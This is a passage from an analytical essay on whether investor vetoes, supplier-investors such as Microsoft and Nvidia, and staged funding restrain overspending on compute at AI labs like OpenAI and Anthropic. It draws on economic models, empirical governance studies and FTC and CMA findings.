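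An investor in a lab who refuses a contract the founders badly want may lose its chance to buy shares in the next funding round. That risk probably deters investors more than the financial cost of a study does. The objector bears the risk alone, while every other shareholder benefits from the refusal.

### Payments with the company's money

So far the controller has paid for consent with its own money. It may be able to use the company's money instead, for example by having the company buy services from the second holder at an inflated price. Gutiérrez and Tribó cite the view that such dealings are usually the main way controllers extract private benefits.

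This undermines even the case in which two holders with a joint stake of 80% stopped the bad project. The second holder owns 40% of the shares and loses 8 on the project. If the company pays it 13.4, it bears 40% of that payment through its shares and is left with 8.04, slightly more than its loss. The controller bears about 5.4 of the payment, less than the 7 it gains from the project, so the project goes ahead. Small shareholders lose 4 on the project and another 2.7 on the payment.

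Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest make such payments riskier, but a favour is hard to identify in a large commercial contract with many terms. Some holders won't need a payment, because they profit directly from the lab's spending on chips.

### Delay in a race

Asking for consent takes time, which matters when labs compete for chips and customers. Suppose a contract worth 20 to shareholders loses 2 for each month of delay. A three-month review costs shareholders 6. A 30% holder with no other interests bears 1.8 of that, so it has a reason to decide quickly. But if it also owns a rival business that gains from the delay, it has a reason to stall, and it can demand more for its consent as the deadline approaches.

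Delay can also be useful, because a lab that waits before signing learns more about demand. The cancelable lease was valuable for the same reason. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly the lab learns and how much more the chips will cost later. A cautious investor who had persuaded Anthropic to order even less in 2025 would have worsened its 2026 shortage.

A fixed review deadline would limit the damage an investor could do by threatening delay. If an investor had 14 days to object and silence counted as consent, it couldn't threaten a longer delay. The investor would still need to see the forecasts before the 14 days began.

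### Selling shares instead of objecting

Large holders can also influence managers without a veto, by selling their shares. *Governance Through Trading and Intervention* (Edmans and Manso, 2011) argues that this works better with several holders than with one. In its model, the manager and the holders first decide how much effort to put into raising the company's value, which for the manager can include giving up private benefits. The holders then learn what the company is worth and trade its shares with people who don't know.

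A single informed holder who discovers wasteful spending will sell slowly, because a large sale would push the price down before the holder had finished selling. Several informed holders compete to sell first, so the price falls closer to what the company is worth. A manager who owns shares expects this and so has more reason to avoid the waste.

With N equal holders, the share price moves by a fraction N/(N + 1) of any change in the company's true value. The two kinds of effort are:

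Manager's effort = mα × N/(N + 1) − 1

Holders' combined effort = hβ/N − 1

Here m and h measure how productive the manager's and holders' efforts are, α is the manager's share of the company, and β is the holders' total share. With more holders, the manager works harder and the holders do less. The company's value is highest when there are m/h − 1 holders.

With the table's invented values of m = 100, h = 20, α = 9% and β = 30%, the best number of holders is four.

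| Holders | Change in value reflected in the price | Manager's effort | Holders' combined effort | Company's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 186.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 201.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2 | 0.5 | 205.5 |
| 5 | 83% | 6.5 | 0.2 | 205.1 |

Later work suggests that selling can have a stronger effect than this. In the model in *The Wall Street Stampede* (Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, 2022), mutual funds react strongly when an informed holder sells, and the funds' own sales add to the pressure on managers.

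The mechanism needs a market for the shares, which a private company may not have. *Governance Problems in Close Corporations*, by Nagar, Petroni and Wolfenzon, gives the example of Freedom Communications, a newspaper company. Some heirs with minority stakes wanted to sell, but the majority owners would neither buy their shares nor take the company public. Investors in a private lab may be similarly stuck if nobody arranges a sale.

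Managers must also care about the share price. Anthropic's founders may care less than most, since they have pledged to give away most of their stock and outside investors can't remove them. They may care more when the lab plans to sell new shares, because at a lower price it must issue more shares to pay for the same chips.

An investor can rarely both veto a compute contract and sell shares based on what it knows about the contract. To judge the contract, it needs to see confidential forecasts, and American insider-trading law generally stops it from selling on what it learns from them. Edmans and Manso therefore apply their American model to outside holders. *Blockholders* shows that the chance to sell before the price falls can make an outside holder less willing to fight a bad decision. A listed lab with many informed outside holders may therefore have a more accurate share price but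 face less direct opposition to its contracts.

### Profitable projects that harm other people

None of these mechanisms gives investors a reason to stop a project that makes money for them and harms everyone else. Suppose a new model would earn shareholders 20 and impose costs of 50 on the public. The controller with 40% gains 8 and the second holder with 30% gains 6, so neither objects. Adding more holders with vetoes would not stop the project if they all expect to profit.

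Investors would object only if the company bore enough of the harm through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. With a gain of 20 and a harm of 50, shareholders would lose money only if the company bore more than 40% of the harm, and bankruptcy limits how much it can bear. Pargendler attributes a similar point to Gilson, who argued that controlling shareholders may harm a country's economy even when the law protects minority investors well.

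Vetoes may even increase total spending on AI. Investors who can stop wasteful projects should be willing to provide more money on better terms, and Gomes and Novaes expect shared control to be most useful at companies that need a lot of finance. A lab could waste less on each project and still build more data centres and larger models than it could afford without vetoes. When investors block a purchase at one lab, a competitor may also buy the chips instead, so the first lab spends less but the industry does not slow down.

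An investor with stakes in several labs might reject a contract that benefits one lab at another's expense. Suppose a contract would earn one lab 4 by taking business worth 6 from another. An investor who owns shares in only the first lab would approve it, but one who owns 10% of each would lose 0.2 overall and veto it. Vravosinos models the decisions of companies with such common owners as the outcome of bargaining among their shareholders. Such investors could slow a race that is costly for all the labs, but they could also restrict competition at customers' expense, so competition authorities might object. They would still have no financial reason to stop a race that was profitable for all the labs but endangered the public.

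An investor could also use a veto to block a cautious delay. Suppose delaying a model would cost shareholders 5 and save the public 30. A 30% holder would lose 1.5, so it would have a financial reason to refuse the delay if its approval right covered changes to the budget or the release plan.

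## Evidence from other companies on blocking power and investment

In theory, several large shareholders could either stop a wasteful project or share the gains from it, so only data can show which they usually do. None of the studies below covers an AI lab. The researchers also couldn't see what boards expected each project to earn, so they used substitutes such as share prices and the spending of similar companies.

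### Chinese companies with several large shareholders

The closest test is *Multiple large shareholders and corporate investment* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2018), which studied 1,640 listed Chinese companies between 2000 and 2014. It defined a large shareholder as anyone with at least 10% of the shares, and about 35% of its yearly company observations had two or more.

Their main measure, investment efficiency, is how strongly a company's investment responds to Tobin's q. This is the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets, and a high value suggests that investors see good opportunities. In simplified form, the estimate is:

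Investment = a + (b + dM) × q + other factors

Investment is the year's spending on fixed assets as a share of total assets, and q is the previous year's value. M is 1 if the company has several large holders and 0 if it has one. In the version that compares each company with itself over time, b was 0.008 and d was 0.004. When q rose by one, a company with one large holder invested an extra 0.8% of its assets, and a company with several invested an extra 1.2%. The difference is modest, since the average company invested 5.6% of its assets a year.

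The measure shows whether companies invest more when they have better opportunities, not whether they spend too much. It is also reliable only if share prices are reasonable. If investors were too optimistic about AI, a lab that spent heavily because its shares were expensive would count as efficient.

To test for overinvestment itself, Jiang and colleagues used a method that the accounting scholar Scott Richardson published in 2006. It predicts a company's investment from its size, debt, cash, age, share returns, past investment and q, and adjusts for the year and the industry. What the prediction misses is the residual:

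Residual = actual investment − predicted investment

A company that invests 9% of its assets when the formula predicts 6% has a residual of three percentage points. Jiang and colleagues ranked companies by residual each year and classed the top third as overinvesting. Having several large holders lowered a company's odds by about 10% of being in the top third rather than the middle third. If a company was equally likely to be in either, its chance of being in the top third would fall from 50% to about 47%. The result was weaker when they predicted investment from growth alone, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they used q alone.

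They found no reliable effect on underinvestment. Their explanation is that a second shareholder can block a project more easily than it can make the controlling shareholder start one.

Richardson's method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. A large residual may mean that a company found an excellent opportunity the formula doesn't capture. The method also compares companies with their peers in the same year, so if a whole industry overspent, its predictions would rise too and few companies would stand out.

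### Whether the holders caused the difference

Large investors may choose companies that already invest well. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues used a change in Chinese share ownership that began in 2005. Until then, the owners of about two-thirds of a typical listed company's shares could not sell them on the stock market. The reform let them sell, but first they had to compensate the other shareholders, usually by giving them shares.

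These transfers pushed some large holders below 10%, where they lost the right to call a special shareholders' meeting. These holders had not chosen to sell, so the change was closer to random than an ordinary sale. The researchers compared 104 companies that went from several large holders to one against 206 companies that kept several.

Investment at the first group became less responsive to q than at the second, by 2.3% of assets for each one-point rise in q. This supports the idea that the extra holders had improved investment. But the estimate is more than five times the gap in the main test, and its margin of error runs from about 0.1% to 4.5%. The companies that lost a holder also seem to have been unusually responsive before the reform, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

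The advantage of having several large holders shrank once the reform let them sell. If the threat of selling had kept managers careful, the holders' influence should have grown. When Jiang and colleagues used growth in assets in place of q, the advantage was clear before the reform and close to zero after it. They conclude that the holders had influenced managers mainly by objecting. Investors in a private lab often cannot sell either, so the years before the reform may be the better comparison for them. The later years, when the advantage was smaller, are more relevant to a listed lab.

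Later research on Chinese companies from 2007 to 2016, almost entirely after the reform, suggests the opposite. It also used Richardson's residual, but measured the combined stake of the second- and third-largest shareholders, however small. Among companies that invested more than predicted, a combined stake ten percentage points larger was associated with additional overinvestment of about 0.8% of assets. The pattern was stronger where the controlling shareholder had more allies on the board, which suggests that the large shareholders were colluding. However, nobody observed collusion. The pattern could also arise if fast-growing companies both attract large investors and spend more than the formula predicts.

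The two sets of results come from different periods and use different definitions of a large holder, so neither disproves the other. Together they show that adding large holders doesn't reliably reduce overinvestment, even within one country.

### Two holders of nearly equal size

The relative size of the stakes may explain some of the disagreement. Cai, Hillier and Wang, in *The Cost of Multiple Large Shareholders*, analysed 11,241 yearly observations of Chinese companies from 2003 to 2011. They looked at what companies were worth, not how much they invested, and fitted a curve of this form:

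Company value = a + bw − kw² + other factors

Here w is the second-largest shareholder's stake divided by the largest shareholder's. Value rises with w until w reaches b/2k, which was about 0.43, and then falls. The largest shareholder owned 38% of the average company, so value peaked when the second owned about 16%. A different measure of relative size gave 12%.

Chinese voting rules help explain the peak. A shareholder needs a 10% stake to call a special meeting, and an ordinary resolution needs more than half the votes cast. A second holder with 12% to 16% can therefore call a meeting and challenge the controlling shareholder. But the controlling shareholder's 38% and a second stake of 12% already add up to half the votes. Once the second stake is much larger than 12%, the two can decide ordinary matters without anyone else, and the second holder may gain more by sharing the benefits than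 by objecting.

Cai and colleagues describe Miangao, a company listed in Shanghai whose two largest shareholders held 29% and 23% of its shares. In 2003, about a quarter of its assets were loans to those two shareholders and their affiliates. The company later wrote off most of the money, and its share price fell by 75% within four years. The second-largest shareholder evidently did not prevent the lending, though this does not prove collusion. Across the whole sample, companies were least likely to have dealings with their largest shareholder when the second-largest stake was medium-sized.

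Companies were also worth less when their two largest shareholders were of the same type, such as two state bodies or two private investors. This fits the idea that similar shareholders agree more easily on how to divide private benefits.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the model by Bennedsen and Wolfenzon, in which several holders of equal size can work well. They also differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, who looked for a similar turning point in investment efficiency and found none. Both Chinese studies could be right if large holders refuse bad projects but take money out of the company in other ways. A company's value may also affect its ownership, although Cai and colleagues got similar results when they used ownership from earlier years.

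### Binding votes on British acquisitions

Studies of large stakes provide little evidence about approval rights, because a large holder may be unable to block anything. Unlike Delaware law, British rules gave shareholders of a listed company a binding vote on its largest acquisitions until 2024. The vote was required if the target was more than 25% of the buyer's size on any of several tests, such as assets, profits or the price relative to the buyer's market value.

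Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, examined 1,264 acquisitions that British companies announced between 1992 and 2010, 383 of which needed a shareholder vote. They measured how the buyer's share price moved relative to the market over the three days around the announcement. They also compared deals just above and just below the 25% threshold for a vote, which should be similar except for the vote.

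| | Vote required | No vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the buyer's share price, all completed deals | +2.5% | +0.8% |
| The same, for deals of similar relative size | +3.0% | +0.8% |
| Average premium for listed targets, deals of similar relative size | 33% | 53% |
| Deals that shareholders voted down | 0 | |

Becht and colleagues think the last row reflects chief executives avoiding terms that shareholders would reject, rather than shareholders approving anything they are offered. If so, an approval right can constrain chief executives even if shareholders never reject a proposal, and the absence of public vetoes at a lab would not show that its investors lack influence.

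In 2010, for example, the British insurer Prudential agreed to buy the Asian life insurance business of the American company AIG. Prudential's shares fell 22% in two days relative to the market, and two firms that advise shareholders on voting recommended rejecting the deal. A hedge fund's public opposition pushed Prudential's chief executive to seek a lower price. AIG refused, the deal collapsed before a vote, and Prudential's share price recovered almost completely.

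Prudential was an exception, since the rule seems to have affected the prices buyers paid more than the number of deals they made. If executives had dropped deals that needed a vote, or shrunk them to avoid one, Becht and colleagues would have found fewer deals just above the 25% line or a cluster just below it, but they found neither. The evidence on premiums is more limited than the evidence on share prices because few targets were listed companies.

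The restraint also had a downside. Of the 20 buyers that announced a deal needing a vote and then withdrew, 16 lost to a rival bidder, and in 14 of those cases the rule did not require the winner to get its own shareholders' approval. Some of those buyers may have been better off losing. But a lab whose investors must approve compute contracts could similarly lose chips to a lab that doesn't need investor approval.

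The 2010 bid for Cadbury by Kraft, an American food company, shows how easily a company can avoid a narrower vote. Kraft planned to issue new shares equal to at least 20% of those outstanding, so New York Stock Exchange rules required a shareholder vote. Warren Buffett, Kraft's largest shareholder, with a 9.4% stake, objected that the price was too high. Kraft then changed the financing and no longer needed the vote. A lab whose investors can veto new shares but not leases could similarly avoid a veto by leasing instead of issuing shares.

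Britain's Financial Conduct Authority removed most of these votes in July 2024 to make London more attractive to listed companies. A buyer must now publish details of a large acquisition, but it generally needs a vote only for a reverse takeover, in which the target is bigger than the buyer or transforms it. One argument for the change was that required votes made British companies' bids slower and less certain. The 14 lost contests suggest this was a real disadvantage, although the share-price evidence suggests shareholders gained from the votes overall.

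### Loans that cap capital spending

Lenders sometimes restrict investment more directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2006) covers 3,720 loan agreements between banks and 1,931 listed American companies from 1996 to 2005. Of these agreements, 32% capped the borrower's capital spending. A 2001 loan to Airborne Express, for example, limited capital spending to $205 million that year, $255 million the next and $305 million the year after.

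Banks mostly used the caps on riskier borrowers. Among rated companies, the caps appeared in 6% of loans to those with investment-grade ratings and 44% of loans to those with lower ratings. A downgrade from just above the investment-grade cutoff to just below it raised the likelihood of a cap by 18 percentage points. Banks were also more likely to impose a cap after a borrower had broken a financial condition of an earlier loan.

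To see whether the caps worked, Nini and colleagues compared spending with the limit in 483 agreements. Measured as a share of assets, spending was up to one percentage point below the cap at nearly 30% of the companies and up to one point above it at about 10%. The pattern was sharper among companies with a new cap. Almost half had spent more than the coming limit in the year before the agreement, but fewer than 10% did afterwards, and over 60% were then up to two points below it.

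Companies in trouble often cut spending anyway, so a fall in spending alone would be weak evidence that the caps caused it. But trouble would not explain why so many companies spent just under the cap in their contract. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), the published version of the same paper, concludes that the caps caused companies to invest less. It also reports that borrowers' market value and operating performance rose after a new cap, so the spending they gave up was probably worth less than it cost, at least on average.

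That result supports the case for approval rights, but lenders have different incentives from shareholders. A lender receives the same interest whether a project does well or spectacularly, so it may reject a risky investment that shareholders should want. A lender might have refused the hypothetical $50 billion lease because of the 0.4 chance of a large loss, even when strong demand was likely enough to make the lease worth signing. Banks also usually imposed caps on weaker borrowers, so caps might look less useful at companies with better opportunities.

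The caps usually covered cash spent on fixed assets and certain leases that accountants treat like purchases. A long contract for cloud services could fall outside this definition, even if it committed the company to pay far more.

### Core Scientific's vote against CoreWeave

A 2025 vote directly involved AI computing. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, ran many of them in data centres owned by Core Scientific. In July 2025 it agreed to buy Core Scientific with shares then worth about $9 billion. CoreWeave said that owning the sites would save more than $10 billion in lease payments over twelve years.

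Core Scientific's shareholders had a vote on CoreWeave's bid because their company was being sold. Two Seas Capital, an investment firm that owned about 6% of Core Scientific, argued that the price was too low. CoreWeave was offering a fixed number of its own shares, so the value of the bid moved with CoreWeave's share price. CoreWeave declined to offer more, and Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal on October 30.

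Dispersed holders can block a large transaction that both boards support, and a holder with 6% can lead the opposition, as the vote shows. But the vote is not evidence that such holders restrain investment. Two Seas objected partly because it was optimistic about demand for AI computing and thought Core Scientific's sites would be worth more on their own. The vote also left CoreWeave's leases at those sites in place and did not close any data centres.

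CoreWeave's shareholders would have lost if it overpaid, but they had no vote on the purchase. The new shares came to less than a tenth of the combined company, well below the level at which exchange rules require approval from the buyer's shareholders.

### How far the findings apply to AI labs

The state controlled about 59% of the Chinese companies in the sample of Jiang and colleagues, and additional large shareholders seemed to help less at those companies than at private ones. The effect might therefore be stronger at an AI lab that the state doesn't control. But additional large shareholders also helped less at companies with a major international auditor and, on one measure, where investors had better legal protection. Both conditions describe a large American company better than a typical Chinese one.

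The type of investor differs too. Investment funds were large shareholders in only 1.6% of the observations, partly because Chinese rules stopped them from owning 10% of a company. At a lab, the main outside investors are often funds or technology companies, and some also sell the lab chips or cloud capacity. The Chinese studies provide little evidence about how such investors behave.

The size of a stake is also a poor guide to power at the labs. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation had nearly equal stakes when OpenAI adopted its current structure, a split that Cai and colleagues associate with collusion. But the Foundation appoints the whole board, which gives it more power than Microsoft. Jiang and colleagues left companies with a majority owner out of their main tests because other shareholders there can rarely contest a decision. Anthropic's founders own far less than half the company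 but hold a majority of the general votes, so its other shareholders have similar difficulty contesting decisions.

Growth makes Richardson's method especially hard to use on a lab. The method predicts this year's investment partly from last year's, which is reasonable for a manufacturer but not for a company whose revenue multiplies within a year. Almost any fast-growing lab would have a large positive residual, whether or not it was wasting money. The method might also miss a take-or-pay cloud contract entirely, because it counts fixed assets and the lab may never own the chips.

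The British evidence is better on cause and effect, but the rule it studied would need rewriting to cover compute. That rule applied only to transactions outside the ordinary course of business, and buying computing capacity is a lab's ordinary business. A 25% threshold would also be too high if it were measured against market value. Anthropic's commitment to Broadcom, the largest it has disclosed to a single supplier, is only about 11% of the valuation expected at its flotation. A lab could therefore sign several contracts of that size without a vote unless the rule added them together.

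Buyers and sellers of companies are used to making deals conditional on approval, and about a third of the British votes took place more than a month after the deal was announced. A chip supplier with other customers waiting may refuse to hold capacity that long. It also has little reason to lower its price just because a lab's investors object, so the price restraint that Becht and colleagues found would probably be weakest when chips are scarce.

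Loan caps come closest to what an investor worried about overspending would want, because they set a numerical limit on investment itself. The clustering just below the caps is strong evidence that such a term can change what a company does. It is less certain that a cap would improve a lab's decisions, since that depends on who sets the limit and how good the lab's opportunities are.

More data from the labs won't soon settle whether investor vetoes improve investment. Suppose three of six labs gave investors a veto, and those three all invested better than the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three labs from six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Even this perfect result would be only moderate evidence, and differences in the labs' founders, products, suppliers and access to cash could also explain it.

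## Investors who sell compute and money paid in stages

The case for giving several large shareholders a veto depends on them losing money when a lab overspends. That is doubtful for investors that also supply the lab, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A contract the lab doesn't need lowers the value of the supplier's shares in the lab, but the supplier may earn much more from the sale than it loses on the shares.

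### A sale that outweighs the shares

Suppose a supplier owns 10% of a lab and sells it $100 billion of capacity at a 40% margin, so the capacity costs the supplier $60 billion to provide. If the lab earns nothing from the capacity, it loses $100 billion. The supplier loses $10 billion on its shares but makes $40 billion on the sale, so it gains $30 billion overall, as long as the lab pays for the capacity. A venture capital fund with the same stake would lose $10 billion.

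A supplier-investor gains from a bad contract if:

mP > sL

Here m is the supplier's profit margin, P is the contract price, s is the supplier's stake in the lab and L is the lab's loss. If the lab loses everything it pays, L equals P, and the supplier gains whenever its margin is larger than its stake. In the example, the supplier would want to stop the sale only if it owned more than 40% of the lab.

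The supplier may also want terms that are worse for the lab than those other shareholders want. The table uses the same hypothetical $50 billion lease, 10% stake and 40% margin as before. In this example, if the lab cancels, the supplier avoids the cost of the remaining capacity but can't rent it to anyone else.

| | Lab's expected result | Supplier's expected profit on the lease | Supplier's total, including its shares |
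|---|---|---|---|
| Lab can't cancel | −$1 billion | $20 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Lab can cancel | +$8 billion | $12.8 billion | $13.6 billion |

The right to cancel is worth $9 billion to the lab but costs the supplier $6.3 billion. A supplier with an approval right might therefore use it to keep the cancellation clause out of the contract.

A supplier-investor's incentives are closer to an ordinary investor's when another company makes the sale. Suppose two suppliers each own 10% of a lab, and each wants to sell it $100 billion of useless capacity at a 40% margin. Each would want to veto the other's contract. But if they agree to approve both, each makes $40 billion on its own sale and loses $20 billion on its shares. With five suppliers and five contracts, each would make $40 billion and lose $50 billion, so they would do better to block all the contracts. Supplier-investors as a group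 have a reason to prevent waste only when their combined percentage stake in the lab is larger than their profit margin on the sales.

### Reasons for a supplier to be careful

The supplier profits only if the lab pays. In the first example, it breaks even when the lab pays 70% of the bill, because it must recover the $60 billion cost and the $10 billion loss on its shares. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion when that year ended, according to Prior (2026). That debt is about three months' revenue and may only reflect the usual delay between billing and payment. Microsoft probably has more at risk in the data centres it builds for OpenAI's future orders.

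In a document obtained by the US Federal Trade Commission, one cloud company wrote that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing equipment or use it internally. This is reasonable if only that one lab fails. But a lab is most likely to default when overall demand for AI has fallen, and other customers would then pay less for the chips too.

When chips are scarce, a supplier has a different reason to hold back. If it could earn a $35 billion profit by selling the same chips to another customer, selling to the lab adds only $5 billion, less than the $10 billion it would lose on its shares. The FTC quotes an employee of one cloud company who complained that a few large customers were getting steep discounts on scarce chips and hoarding them. A supplier with another buyer may turn the lab away, but it will sell the chips to that buyer, so total spending on AI won't necessarily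 fall.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google own shares in AI labs and also develop models that compete with those labs' models. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, CNA reported. Like any investor with a rival business, they have more reason to obstruct a lab's good contracts than its bad ones.

A supplier's own shareholders may object as well, since they lose money if it builds data centres for a customer that can't pay. Corden (2026) reports an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft's shareholders might reasonably want the company to depend less on one customer. But a supplier that depends this heavily on a lab may prefer to lend the lab more money rather than let it fail.

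### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies involved to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They removed many details to protect trade secrets and did not name the company in most findings.

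The control rights the staff describe mainly let the cloud company give its views. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff do not describe a right to approve the lab's spending on compute, though the redacted text could include one. A cloud company with only the rights they describe could argue against a contract but could not stop it.

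Exclusivity terms gave the cloud companies more power, although they covered where the labs did business, not how much they spent. More than one partnership restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

The cloud companies also received information that most shareholders never see, including the labs' finances and infrastructure plans. One company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand. Cloud companies may therefore be the investors best able to judge a compute contract, but they also profit from selling the compute.

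All three partnerships required the lab to spend much of its partner's investment on that partner's cloud services, which the FTC calls circular spending. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion and the lab spends $8 billion of it on the supplier's cloud, again at a 40% margin. The supplier gets $3.2 billion back as profit, so the most it can lose is $6.8 billion. According to press reports the FTC collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

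One cloud company has said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But the documents suggested that more than one company saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Investment on these terms encourages a lab to spend on compute, because the lab can't get the money without placing the order.

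The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships. It can investigate a deal that gives one company at least material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. It published its decisions as *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc.* (2025).

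| Partnership | The partner's say over the lab's decisions | The CMA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Could consult, advise and raise concerns about significant business issues | Left open, because Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
| Google and Anthropic | Similar rights to consult, which other investors also had; no board seat | No material influence |
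| Microsoft and OpenAI | Vetoes generally limited to typical investor protections; no right to appoint a director | A high degree of material influence, but not control |

The CMA found that Anthropic's compute, distribution and funding agreements with Google did not give Google material influence, for example by requiring Anthropic to get Google's consent to a course of action. Anthropic also bought compute from both Amazon and Google, apparently to avoid depending on either. OpenAI had relied on Microsoft alone for compute for years, which gave Microsoft more influence than its formal vetoes did. The CMA concluded that this reliance let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI.

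Microsoft's influence sometimes concerned its own products. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the public version of the CMA's decision does not establish that Microsoft stopped it. The CMA also found that OpenAI had at times acted against Microsoft's interests, including by finding other investors and sources of compute.

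### How Microsoft traded its rights over compute

An exclusive supplier can restrain a lab by building too little capacity. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was too slow to provide servers, according to press coverage cited by the FTC. This is one of the clearer signs that an investor limited a lab's computing. But OpenAI wanted to buy elsewhere, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages.

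| Date | What Microsoft gave up | What Microsoft got or kept |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The exclusive right to supply most new capacity | A right of first refusal, and a large new order for its Azure cloud |
| October 2025 | The right of first refusal | A further $250 billion of Azure orders, and longer rights to use OpenAI's technology |
| April 2026 | The exclusive right to host OpenAI's products | A share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, and access to its models that no longer depends on how advanced they become |

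Each change in the table was part of a larger agreement, so none was a simple exchange. In January 2025, Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with other companies. This allowed OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to start Stargate, a project to spend an initial $100 billion on American data centres. If Microsoft had enforced its exclusive rights, it might have stopped or delayed the project.

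The October 2025 agreement accompanied OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the company afterward, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI had earlier told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over the restructuring. The CMA did not name that right in its published decision but considered it a normal protection for a financial investor. Microsoft may therefore have given its consent partly in exchange for cloud orders, much as a veto holder accepts a side payment in the theoretical models.

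Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on these sales. If OpenAI lost the entire $250 billion, Microsoft would bear $67.5 billion of the loss through its 27% stake, so it would need a 27% margin on the sales to break even. If OpenAI lost half the money, Microsoft would need a 13.5% margin. The stake gives Microsoft a reason to care about waste at OpenAI, but probably not enough reason to refuse the orders.

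The last change to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft followed a dispute over Amazon. OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this might breach its contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had considered suing. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, but its products must still launch on Azure first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

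Microsoft still receives 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, up to a cap, even when OpenAI sells through a rival's cloud. Microsoft can therefore gain from OpenAI's growth even when that growth is unprofitable. If OpenAI spends an extra $10 billion and takes in an extra $8 billion, it pays Microsoft $1.6 billion and loses $3.6 billion in all. Microsoft's share of that loss, through its 27% stake, is just under $1 billion. Unless payments have already reached the cap, Microsoft ends up more than $600 million ahead, even if another company supplied all the chips.

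None of the published terms required OpenAI to buy less compute. Microsoft could influence where OpenAI bought capacity and could charge for its cooperation, but each time it gave up a right, OpenAI became freer to buy from other suppliers.

### Refusing the next payment

An investor without a veto can still refuse to provide more money. It can also promise a large sum but pay it in stages, with a condition on each payment. Whether this can substitute for a veto depends on the conditions, the contracts the lab has already signed and whether someone else will provide the money.

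Suppose an investor agrees to fund the hypothetical lease with five yearly payments of $10 billion, and may stop if revenue falls short of a target. The lab misses the target after two payments. If the lab can cancel the lease, the investor can stop paying and nobody spends the remaining $30 billion. If the lab can't cancel, it still owes the $30 billion. Refusing to pay might then bankrupt the lab and lose the investor the $20 billion it has already put in, so the investor may keep paying. Staged funding therefore restrains a lab best when the lab's contracts have exit dates that match the payments.

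A revenue target at least tests whether customers want what the lab is building. If payment instead depends on installing more chips, the lab can meet the condition by spending, even if it has no customers for the added capacity.

### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It would pay in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Data centres are often measured by their power supply, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

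Nvidia planned to invest an average of $10 billion in OpenAI per gigawatt. If it made more than that in profit on each gigawatt, it would recover its investment even if the shares became worthless. Nvidia would have kept its money if OpenAI built nothing, but tying the investment to construction rewarded spending and gave OpenAI no reason to ask whether it needed the tenth gigawatt.

Nvidia and OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent. Nvidia soon warned its shareholders that there might never be a final agreement and left the plan out of its forecast of data-centre orders. Talks stalled in January 2026, when some people at Nvidia doubted OpenAI's business model, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In February, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion with no conditions about installing chips.

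The evidence that Nvidia's retreat restrained OpenAI is weak, although it looks like a large investor refusing to finance too much compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly explained the change by saying that OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI also found plenty of money elsewhere. Its funding round closed in March with $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. OpenAI's target for compute spending rose between February and July, though it might have risen further with Nvidia's other $70 billion.

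The new terms removed a reward for installing Nvidia's chips without adding any test of whether OpenAI needed them. OpenAI also agreed to take dedicated capacity on Nvidia's next generation of systems, so Nvidia kept a large customer.

AMD has used similar incentives. In October 2025, it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as OpenAI installs six gigawatts of AMD's chips, so OpenAI can own more of its supplier by buying more from it. AMD also promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply Anthropic with more than $20 billion of computing capacity. If AMD earned a 25% margin on the first $20 billion of sales, it would recover the full $5 billion. UA.News reports that AMD and Google both make part of their funding for Anthropic depend on leases or on getting their equipment running, conditions that also reward spending.

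### SoftBank's and Amazon's conditions

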